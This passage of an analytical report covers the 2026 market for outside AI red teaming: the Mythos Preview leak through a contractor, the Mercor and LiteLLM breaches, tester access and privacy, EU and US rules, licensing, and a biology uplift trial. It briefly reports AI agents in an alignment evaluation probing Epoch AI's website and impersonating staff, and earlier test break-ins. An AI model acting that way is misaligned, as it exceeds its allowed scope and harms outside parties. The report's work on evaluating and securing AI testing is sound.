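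The practices also give the tested company more control over its testers. Anthropic will work with each evaluator to decide whether a test of an unreleased model can safely use the internet. That is reasonable after what happened, but the developer benefits commercially if testing offline makes its model look less capable of serious attacks. A vendor refused internet access should therefore say in its report what it could not test.

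Irregular promised a white paper on running cyber evaluations safely, and OpenAI said it would contribute. As of 3 November, the paper still had no publication date. Customers need at least the part on internet access soon, because Irregular itself calls the lack of common standards urgent.

METR's independent investigation doesn't appear to be public yet either. On 9 September, Anthropic announced a signed agreement that gives METR access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The two sides can extend the initial eight-week term, which would have ended in early November if it began with the announcement. In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It assesses a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August and does not replace an investigation of the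 break-ins. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and METR expects different terms in future.

Other testers have had incidents since Anthropic published its list. In October 2026, AI agents in a test involving another outside firm, Trajectory Labs, probed the website of the research organisation Epoch AI and impersonated staff. According to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026), the agents did not access any private data. Trajectory's test was an alignment evaluation, which examines how a model behaves more than how well it can hack, so rules written only for cyber tests might not have covered it.

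## Mythos Preview and Mercor: leaks through outside contractors

Unauthorized people can gain access to an AI model through a developer's outside contractors. In April 2026, a small group gained access to Claude Mythos Preview through a vendor's environment. Anthropic had withheld the model from general release because of its hacking abilities. The group reportedly used information from an earlier breach at Mercor, a firm that supplies AI developers with training data and expert labour.

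Both events matter to the red-teaming market because outside testers get similar access to unreleased models and learn similar secrets, though there is no public evidence that either event involved a red-teaming engagement.

### The Mercor breach

Mercor recruits engineers, lawyers, doctors and other specialists to produce material that developers use to train AI models. Its customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Mercor used LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI models from different companies.

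In late March 2026 a hacking group called TeamPCP published two malicious versions of LiteLLM. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), the group had obtained a LiteLLM maintainer's credentials by attacking a widely used security scanner. The malicious versions collected passwords and access keys from computers that installed them. They were available for a few hours at most, but Mercor told Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected.

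Mercor confirmed the breach but not its extent. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have up to four terabytes of the firm's data, including source code and database records. Wired reported that the stolen material might also reveal how Mercor's customers select and label training data. Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI investigated but kept its projects going. In July, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reported that Mercor was discussing a valuation of $20 billion, twice that of the previous October. The article's headline says the breach "cost it Meta", but investors evidently expected the firm to recover.

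Attackers compromised LiteLLM again in October. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the company had accidentally published a key in May and removed the file, but never cancelled the key. Within hours of releasing a new malicious version, the attackers were trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they could reach. A firm that tests models for several developers is an attractive target because it holds many such credentials.

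### What Anthropic confirmed and what Bloomberg reported

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave about 50 organisations access so that they could secure their own software. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that members of a private Discord channel had been using the model since the day of the announcement.

Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no evidence that the activity had gone beyond that environment or affected its own systems.

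The rest of the story comes from Bloomberg, which relied on an unnamed source, documents, screenshots and a live demonstration. One member of the group worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). The group used this member's credentials and guessed the model's online address. They based the guess on the address format of Anthropic's other models, which the Mercor breach had revealed, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*. Bloomberg's unnamed source also said the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models.

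The screenshots and demonstration are good evidence that the group had access, but much weaker evidence of how it got in. The link to Mercor seems to rest mainly on the unnamed person's account.

As of April, Anthropic had not confirmed how the group gained access, whether it had cut the group off, or whether anyone had used the model's offensive abilities, according to the trade site VKTR. Any findings Anthropic has since published from its investigation have attracted little attention. The company went on to expand the programme in June, giving 150 more organisations access for a total of about 200, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

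### Why red teaming carries the same risk

Bloomberg described the contractor's job as evaluating models, which could mean anything from rating ordinary answers to attacking the model. The difference hardly matters for security, because an outside red teamer also needs credentials for an unreleased model, often works from home, and may belong to a firm whose security the developer can't inspect.

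Mercor recruits red teamers. Before the breach, it posted an advert, *AI Red-Teamer*, for people to join "a pod" that would attack models and produce data for its customers. A more recent advert, *AI Safety Red Teamer*, offers $70 to $84 an hour for finding jailbreaks and documenting weaknesses in frontier models, in subjects that include hacking and biological security. The work is fully remote and open to independent contractors in about 40 countries. Nobody has reported that the stolen data included red-teaming results, but Mercor presumably holds such results.

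An outside test puts at least six kinds of secret at risk.

| What can leak | Who could use it, and how |
|---|---|
| Access to the model | Criminals could use its abilities, perhaps without the usual safeguards |
| The model's existence and abilities | Rivals and investors could learn a developer's plans |
| Unpatched weaknesses the model has found | Hackers could attack the affected software before its makers repair it |
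| Successful attacks on the model | Anyone could repeat them until the developer fixes the model |
| The developer's methods | Rivals could copy its training or safety techniques |
| The testers' private questions | The developer could train on them, and criminals could learn from dangerous ones |

*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Mozilla used a preview of Mythos to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. A list of those vulnerabilities, if stolen before the repairs, would have been valuable because it would have given the thief many possible ways to attack Firefox users.

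Developers can also leak information through their own mistakes, so keeping all testing in-house would not eliminate the risk. Anthropic revealed the existence of Mythos in March, when it left close to 3,000 files open to the public. Fortune (2026) found a draft blog post among them that described the model and its cybersecurity risks.

### Protections and what they cost the test

With named accounts, each tester signs in personally and can use only the models on their list. If Anthropic had checked every request for Mythos Preview against such a list, guessing the address would not have helped the group unless the contractor's list included the model. It isn't public whether the contractor's permissions covered Mythos. Named accounts interfere little with testing, but they cause delays when a vendor needs a chemist or a Malay speaker at short notice. They also can't stop an authorised person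 from sharing a password or a screen.

Rate limits cap the number of requests an account can send, which reduces what a thief can do with a stolen account. They can also greatly weaken a test, because rare failures take many attempts to find. Suppose an attack works once in 1,000 independent tries and the vendor has three days. With a limit of 1,000 requests a day, the vendor has a 95% chance of seeing the attack work at least once. With a limit of 100 a day, the chance is 26%. A developer can raise the limit for testers, but that also makes their accounts more useful to a thief.

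Logging lets a developer look for strange behaviour. *Anthropic's Mythos breach was humiliating* (Hart, 2026) quotes the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik, who points out that Anthropic can log and track the use of its models. Hart argues that the company evidently wasn't monitoring closely enough, since a reporter uncovered the breach. The group reportedly avoided hacking tasks partly to escape notice, so a monitor that looked only for dangerous requests might have missed the group's activity.

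A developer can often detect a stolen account without reading any requests. It can record who connected, from where and how often, and compare this with the vendor's staff list and schedule. The developer can learn more by reading the requests, including whether testers are staying within the agreed limits, but it then also sees the testers' questions.

Some customers can ask a developer not to keep their requests, an arrangement known as zero data retention. According to *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026), Anthropic introduced a system for businesses in September 2026 that combines this with automated monitoring for misuse. A similar arrangement could suit outside testers, but their legitimate attacks would set off the monitor, as they did in Irregular's tests.

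In on-site testing, the testers work in the developer's building and on its machines. Credentials don't leave the premises, and staff can check who is in the room. But the testers may have to leave their own attack tools behind, and fewer specialists will be available for a week in San Francisco than for a few hours online. Testers with classified questions may be unable to bring them. The developer's staff can also watch what the testers try, which makes it harder to keep a method secret for the next test.

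A secure computing environment could protect both the developer and the tester. One version uses an enclave, an isolated area of a chip that even the machine's owner can't inspect. The developer supplies the model, the tester supplies the questions, and only the agreed results come out. The technology is still immature. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes an early demonstration that could run only benchmarks and had to reveal the model's architecture to the tester. Benchmarks aren't enough for a red team, which has to adapt its attacks to the model's replies.

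Confidentiality agreements let a developer sue or drop a vendor that reveals its secrets, and they may make the developer willing to share more. But they work by deterrence, so they do little against theft like the one at Mercor, which didn't choose to release its customers' data. Their main drawback for testing is that a tester who finds a new kind of attack may be unable to ask colleagues elsewhere whether they have seen it. They can also limit what testers publish.

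### The testers' private questions

Bucknall and colleagues argue that testers need privacy too, although most discussion of outside testing treats the developer as the party with secrets. They say there is a mutual privacy problem if each side needs something the other wants to hide. In their notation, P_M is what the model's owner wants to hide from the tester, and R_E is what the tester needs from the owner. P_E is what the tester wants to hide, and R_M is what the owner needs from the tester. The problem exists if P_M ∩ R_E and P_E ∩ R_M are both non-empty.

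In a red-teaming engagement, both the developer and the tester usually have something to keep private. A tester may need a version of the model without safeguards, which the developer wants to keep away from outsiders. The developer wants proof that the tester is staying within the agreed limits, and the obvious way to get it is to watch the tester's attacks.

A developer that sees a vendor's private attacks can train on them. Suppose the vendor has 200 attacks, and 40% of them succeed against a model. The developer trains the next version to resist 100 of them, but 40% of the other 100 still succeed. The vendor will then measure an attack success rate of 20%, although the model is no better at resisting attacks it hasn't seen. This can happen without any intention to cheat, for instance if logged requests end up in a large training dataset.

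The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private set because questions sent to a company's servers might leak.

Bucknall and colleagues compare the problem to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Some of the company's cars used signs such as the steering wheel's position to recognise an official test, and ran their emission controls properly only then. An AI developer would not need to detect the test, because it usually knows when outsiders are testing and it controls the system. A dishonest developer could give the tester a safer version than the one customers get, and named accounts make this easier because they identify the tester's requests.

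A partial remedy is to give every version of a model a unique identifier that reveals nothing about how the model works. Testers could then state which version they attacked, and customers could compare it with the one they use. But the developer would still issue the identifiers, so outsiders would need a way to verify them, which cryptography may eventually provide.

Verifying that a developer isn't keeping the questions is harder. Bucknall and colleagues knew of no work on a cryptographic guarantee that a model's operator isn't logging requests. They also found that many proposals for secure testing protect only the developer. In one, the developer would read and approve all the tester's code before it ran. A neutral intermediary could instead see both sides' secrets and pass on to each side only what it needs. This requires no new technology, but developers would have to give up some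 control, and the intermediary would become another place where secrets could leak.

### Narrow access and weaker results

Developers have good reasons to keep access narrow. The most advanced models cost at least tens of millions of dollars to train, and details of their safeguards could help people bypass them. Even next-token probabilities, which a model calculates before choosing each word or part of a word, can let an outsider work out part of the model's internal structure. The Mythos case also suggests that one contractor's access can be enough to defeat a restricted release.

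Testers reply that narrow access makes their results less reliable. If they can test only the model with its safeguards on, they can't measure how risky it is without them. Seeing next-token probabilities also saves many repeated requests. If a model has a 2% chance of starting its reply to a forbidden request with "Yes", a tester who sees the probabilities can learn this from one request instead of several hundred. Access to the model's internals lets software search for successful attacks much more efficiently.

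Developers also argue that they could help testers more if they knew what the testers were doing. Anthropic said in 2023 that, after reading the final report on a test of one of its models by METR, then called ARC, it realised it could have helped the testers find more worrying behaviour if it had known their approach. This is a fair point, but a developer can offer most of that help by telling testers more about the model, without seeing their questions. The testers may then waste time rediscovering what the developer already knows, which Bucknall and colleagues consider acceptable for the sake of independence.

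The two sides' arguments conflict less if you separate how many people have access from how much each person can see. David Lindner, a security executive quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, thought a leak of Mythos was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. If each person has a 0.1% chance of leaking a model, the chance of at least one leak is 86% with 2,000 people and 5% with 50. The reported leak came through a contractor rather than a partner company, but the same calculation applies to contractors.

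The Mythos leak is therefore a good argument for fewer and better-controlled accounts, but a weaker one for limiting trusted testers to shallow access. Deep access does make each leak more harmful, so developers should reserve it for a small group with strong security. Large tester pools can work on models that are already public or have their safeguards switched on.

Vendors have little power to insist on such an arrangement because outside tests are mostly voluntary, and a developer that dislikes a tester's conditions can refuse the test. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a badly drafted law requiring outside tests could give testers too much power and seriously compromise the security of the models.

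## The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice: regulation as a source of demand

The EU AI Act already requires adversarial testing of the most capable models, but it does not require an outside tester. The voluntary Code of Practice, which most large Western developers have signed, does require one, with two exceptions. If legal compliance drives the market for red teaming, the effect should be easiest to see in the EU.

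### What Article 55 and the Code require

Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm from a model's advanced abilities. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers must evaluate these models, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing" (Future of Life Institute, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*). They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. The article doesn't specify who should do the testing, so a developer can comply using only its own staff.

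The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, adds independent external evaluators to the company's own testers. Every signatory must examine four risks: loss of control of a model, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. The external evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience testing models, and proper information security.

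In return, the developer gives the evaluators adequate access, information, computing power and time. Where appropriate, access includes the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The Code gives 20 business days as a suitable period for most risks and methods, whereas Irregular usually had 48 to 72 hours. The periods aren't strictly comparable, because the 20 business days include designing and debugging a test, and Irregular may have had its scenarios ready. The Code also forbids developers to store or analyse the evaluators' questions and the model's answers without permission, but outsiders still can't verify whether developers comply.

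A developer does not need outside evaluators in two situations. In the first, the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one that has been through the process or was on the market before the Code appeared. It must score no higher than the earlier model on tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. This exempts many small and cheap models but should rarely exempt a new flagship. A series of small gains, each judged immaterial, could still add up to a model noticeably more capable than the last one outsiders examined.

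The second exception applies when a developer searches early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and still can't appoint a qualified evaluator. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model is safe enough. The *Position Statement* from interface, a European think tank, had recommended a very similar rule with a four-week search, partly to give new testing firms enough certainty to enter the market. A developer could exploit this exception by offering a low fee and three days of access, then reporting that nobody suitable had applied.

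The developer must explain in a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, why it chose its outside evaluator or, if it used none, which exception applied. The public may see only a summary of the report, so a business buying access to the model may be unable to check the explanation.

### When is a paid tester independent?

The Code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, but it doesn't specify when ordinary fees become financial dependence. Alice's largest accounts may each provide about a tenth of its recurring revenue, and it could probably survive losing one. A start-up with only two customers of equal size gets half its income from each. If the definition is read strictly, the start-up isn't independent of either customer, and many specialist firms would fail for the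 same reason. A looser reading would exclude little more than subsidiaries and close partners.

Under the Code, developers must also give independent evaluators free access to a model after its release. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. This should produce more outside testing, but developers don't have to pay for the work, so the commercial opportunities are narrower than the list of duties suggests.

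| Duty | Who can do the work |
|---|---|
| Adversarial testing under Article 55 | The developer's own staff |
| Evaluation before release under the Code | Staff and outside evaluators, unless an exception applies |
| Evaluation after release under the Code | Outsiders with free access but no guaranteed fee |
| Assessment of most high-risk systems | The provider's own staff |
| Assessment of AI in some regulated products | Often an officially approved inspection body |

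The Frontier Model Forum (2025), which represents the developers, likewise describes outside assessments as a complement to internal work.

### Who signed, and what enforcement looks like so far

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared the external testing of eight developers with the Code's rule. Four of the eight (Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba) are not on the Commission's list. They must still obey Article 55 if their models fall under it, but they can propose another way of complying, which need not involve outside testers.

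Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the AI Office can now demand documents and access to models, order corrections, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Three weeks later the office sent its first formal requests for information, which included extra questions on Article 55 for developers of the most capable models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their recent safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

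The office has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts who led the chapter's drafting assumed that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, so 36 staff would mean between two and seven people per company. They wanted a safety unit of 100. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. Uuk describes an open letter complaining that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

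The AI Office also buys outside help. It set aside €9.08 million for technical assistance in six lots, five of them on specific risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* announces that the non-profit's consortium won the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The work includes assessing frontier models, and the AI Office, rather than the company being tested, chooses and pays the tester.

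### High-risk systems after the delay

Most businesses don't train frontier models, so the Act affects them mainly through its rules for high-risk systems, such as software that selects job applicants. Providers of these systems must test them, keep records, and protect them against attempts to manipulate their behaviour. Providers usually assess their own compliance. The main exceptions are some biometric systems and AI inside products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices.

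These rules have not yet taken effect. The EU amended the Act in 2026, moving the date for systems on the high-risk list to 2 December 2027 and for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, attributes the change partly to delays in the technical standards. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 had published only one standard, on quality management. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) says the amendments keep the law's main provisions. Raposo, a critic of the original rules, agrees in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that little of substance changed and argues that the EU merely gave itself more time.

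The list of high-risk uses is also a poor guide to who needs a red team. It includes AI that sets health insurance prices. An insurer's claims assistant would probably fall outside that category because it sets no prices, but fraudsters have much more reason to attack it.

### Does compliance drive the market?

The EU's rule on external evaluators can support only a small market by itself. Suppose 15 developers each release two models a year that need outside evaluation for all four risks. At an invented price of €500,000 each, those 120 evaluations would cost €60 million a year, which is less than Alice's recurring revenue alone. With five developers releasing one model each, the total falls to €10 million.

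No public survey seems to cover why buyers paid for an AI red team, and the figures vendors give investors don't show this either. Alice and Palo Alto Networks report revenue for whole product lines, without separating customers who had a legal duty from those who were worried about attacks. Some vendors, such as CyCraft, sell compliance reports, so regulation probably accounts for part of the demand.

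The best direct testimony comes from *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, published by Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI. Shea Brown, who runs the audit firm BABL AI, told Fathom that legal and risk pressures would start generating demand "pretty soon", which suggests they had not yet generated much. Brown had no commercial reason to understate these pressures. But Fathom spoke to a handful of practitioners and did not measure what buyers spend.

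The order of events is also evidence against compliance as the main cause of demand. OpenAI used outside testers in 2022, two years before the EU adopted the Act. Meta bought hacking tests from Irregular without signing the Code. Reflection, which was not on the Commission's list of signatories in September, paid Gray Swan to attack Beam. The large funding rounds of Alice, HiddenLayer and Zenity came in the summer of 2026, just after the EU postponed its high-risk rules.

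Compliance could explain some of the spending, since investors may look years ahead and businesses may buy tests early to be ready for a deadline. It does not explain why developers bought outside tests when the law would have accepted internal ones. Fear of an incident explains that better. A company whose agent handles customers' money has a reason to test it whether or not a regulator asks, and the break-ins of 2026 showed how quickly something seen in a test can happen to a real victim.

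### Contracts, procurement and insurers

A customer can also demand a test as a condition of doing business. Fathom reports that companies deploying AI want independent assurance they can point to. Cloud companies faced a similar demand for SOC 2, a report on a supplier's security controls. No general law requires the report, but many corporate customers won't sign a contract without one. If a hospital group refuses to connect its records to an insurer's AI assistant until an outsider has attacked the assistant, the insurer will pay for the test much as it would if a law required it. The demand might still originate in law if the hospital group is passing on a legal duty of its own.

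Government procurement rules have been less demanding. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it. Agencies may do this testing themselves, so the rule does not necessarily create work for vendors.

Insurers could be stricter because they pay when a test misses something. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, published a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1 in 2025 and links it to insurance cover. Certified companies need outside testers to check every quarter how well their agents withstand attacks. Each certified product therefore gives a vendor four jobs a year, which is more regular work than the EU's rules provide.

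Discounts for testing can make financial sense for an insurer. Suppose a policy covers $5 million of damage, and thorough testing followed by repairs cuts the yearly chance of a full claim from 4% to 2%. The testing saves the insurer $100,000 a year on average, so it could offer the customer a discount of up to that amount. These numbers are invented, and insurers have very few past AI claims from which to estimate real ones. Until they have more, they may prefer to exclude the risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, and an insurer that uses them has no reason to ask for a test.

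A start-up that sells both a standard and the related insurance wants many companies to pass. Bearing much of the cost of claims should discourage it from passing them too easily, but it has more reason to be lenient if other insurers bear most of that cost.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City provides unusually good evidence of what can happen when a law does require an outside audit. Since July 2023 the city has enforced a rule that employers may use software to score or rank job applicants only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results.

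The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial group, dividing the group's selection rate by that of the most frequently selected group. If the software advances 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The city's rule doesn't require an employer to stop using software with a low ratio, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

Student investigators for *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, searched the websites of 391 employers for these audits and found 18. The compliance rate can't be calculated from these counts, because employers that don't use such software need no audit. The rule also covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and each employer decides whether its own does. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law.

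The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and found it ineffective. City officials had checked 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. They also made test calls to the city's complaints line, which misdirected three-quarters of them.

The city can fine an employer $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so a year of use without an audit could cost an employer about $546,500. Employers had little reason to fear these fines while officials missed most violations, and the law created much less work for testing firms than one would expect from its text.

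### How a required test becomes a formality

The EU is better placed than New York City to enforce its rules. It supervises perhaps 15 companies instead of thousands, it can use the amount of computing used in training as a starting point for deciding who is covered, and a signatory with no outside evaluator has to explain why. A developer is therefore unlikely to ignore the Code's rule completely and more likely to hire an evaluator for a shallow test.

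In *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (Brown, 2026), the head of BABL AI recalls that most of the requirements in the EU's audits of large online platforms concerned procedure, such as whether a platform had a process for managing risk and followed its own policies. Accounting firms could check these requirements, but there were few agreed criteria for judging how the platforms' algorithms behaved, so each audit firm had to develop its own.

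The Code requires tests that match the skill of likely attackers. This is meant to stop an AI developer from complying just by having a vendor run 200 well-known jailbreaks, which could satisfy a purely procedural rule. Developers must also send the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If a grader misjudged 5% of the replies, five samples would have only a 23% chance of including a mistake. The office can ask for more samples, but its staff must have time to read them.

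Brown argues that an international standard, ISAE 3000, already covers independence and reporting, so the profession doesn't need new rules on them. The standard distinguishes the company responsible for a system, the party that commissions the check, the professional who carries it out and the people who rely on the result. It also requires suitable criteria, which AI testing lacks. "The system is safe" is too vague to audit. A claim that fewer than 1% of a defined set of attacks succeed within 100 attempts would be specific enough, although someone would still have to justify the set and the threshold. Brown sells audits and would gain if regulators adopted this approach, but the platform audits support the point about criteria.

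### California, New York and the federal proposals

American states have so far mainly required developers to disclose any outside testing they do. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. For each new model, they must also state the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, but a developer that used none could still comply by saying so. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and, after amendments, largely follows California's approach.

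Anthropic put forward two federal proposals in the autumn of 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the labs, and government power to block risky training. In October, Politico had published a confidential bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, evaluators would need no licence under the bill, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one before Congress. Anthropic promised to rewrite a different part of it, on overriding state laws.

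| Rule or proposal | Position on outside testing | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Required, with two exceptions | Voluntary, but the underlying law is enforceable |
| California's SB 53 | Developers disclose whether they used it | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Largely follows California | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Amodei's plan | Required, with some evaluators inside labs | Proposal |
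| Anthropic's draft bill | Evaluators need no licence | Draft |

Of these, Amodei's plan would probably create the most work for testers. The state laws may create some indirectly, since a developer that has to publish whether outsiders examined its model may not want to admit that none did.

### Should testers need a licence?

Supporters of licensing argue first that buyers have difficulty judging quality. Brown told Fathom that clients can't tell from the outside which firms can do the work, and would build accreditation before anything else. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN adds that people will always suspect bias when the tested company pays, so someone above the testers should check that they follow the rules. A regulator can also revoke a licence. If developers can choose any firm as their evaluator, they can pick the most accommodating one.

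The EU already sets conditions for red teamers in finance. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act requires certain financial firms, chosen by authorities, to undergo attack tests on their live systems at least every three years. The testers must hold a certificate from an accreditation body or follow a formal code of conduct, and they need professional indemnity insurance. Firms that use their own staff must bring in outside testers for every third test. Lawmakers wrote these rules for computer systems in general, but they show that a government can require qualifications without running the tests itself.

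Opponents of licensing reply that there are too few capable testers to exclude any. Suppose developers need 100 evaluations a year and ten firms can each do 12. If only six firms obtain a licence, capacity falls from 120 to 72. Under a rule like the EU's, developers could skip outside testing for the other 28 by truthfully reporting that they found no qualified evaluator. Large consultancies could also handle the paperwork more easily than small specialist firms. Many of the best attackers in Gray Swan's contests would have no obvious way to qualify unless a licensed firm employed them.

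A licence also needs a standard of competence, and Brown describes the field as "the Wild West", with no agreement on what counts as sufficient testing. Formal qualifications do not guarantee independence either, since Arthur Andersen's accountants were qualified when they audited Enron. Virginia's legislature has asked a commission to study whether a system of independent verification organisations is feasible, including whether usable measures of risk exist. The commission's report was due on 1 November.

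Anthropic would benefit from a wide choice of evaluators, so its preference for no licence deserves somewhat less weight. But evaluators are in short supply, and a full licence based on testing skill seems premature while nobody can specify what share of a system's weaknesses a competent firm should find. Singapore's voluntary accreditation doesn't specify this either. A narrower licence could cover conflicts of interest, data security and the containment of dangerous tests, all of which inspectors already know how to check. A containment inspection might have found Irregular's open internet connection.

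## A biology trial with 153 novices: who pays to test for catastrophic risks

The EU's Code of Practice asks developers to examine whether their models could help someone carry out a biological attack. Active Site, a research non-profit rather than a commercial red-teaming vendor, ran the largest public trial on that subject in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. It received grants for the work from the Frontier Model Forum and two philanthropic funders, Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation.

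The trial measured uplift, which is how much more people can do with a model than without it. Developers need to know this before they can decide how strong a model's safeguards must be. The trial wasn't red teaming in the strict sense, because nobody attacked a model.

### How the trial worked

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

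Participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks. Three core tasks together modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but the researchers used low-risk materials and kept the tasks separate so that nobody made anything dangerous. All participants received safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI, but no laboratory instructions, so they had to work out which methods, materials and equipment they needed. The models ran without the safety classifiers that screen for dangerous requests.

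The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, which was completing all three core tasks. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. Four people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%).

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The largest gap, 69% to 55%, narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the work, with more of its members completing 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Even so, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

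### How much the result rules out

The trial had only nine successes, and two more in the AI group would have put that group ahead. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or raised it from 6.6% to about 17%.

Subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without it. The ratio between these rates, 2.25, is inside the interval, but the gap of 15 percentage points is too large, because the counts are compatible with a gap of at most about 7 points in AI's favour. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn many novices into competent laboratory workers in eight weeks, but weak evidence about whether they doubled a small chance of success.

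After the trial, Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. They calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. On a standard calculation, a 90% chance would have required roughly 870 participants, nearly six times the 153 in the trial.

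A later analysis makes the result less reassuring. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published in November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the AI group's transcripts and notebooks with colleagues from the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. They looked at one task with a planning step that participants could do entirely at a computer. In the original data, 56 of the 60 participants who reached this step seemed to have got it right. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a plan that could work, and 12 of those 29 succeeded.

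Bad advice from the models was therefore part of the problem, along with the novices' lack of hands-on experience. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and expect that a new trial could find a larger effect. Models already help novices much more with computer-based tasks. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on such tasks as those with only the internet.

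The funding could also raise doubts, because the Frontier Model Forum's members are the companies that build the models, and they benefit from a finding that AI gives novices little help. The forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. According to Hong and colleagues, funders commented on the design but had no authority over it. Advance registration and blind judging left the funders little room to influence the main result. The researchers lowered the pass mark for one task after the trial, but before they learned who had been in which group.

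### A laboratory trial beside an enterprise test

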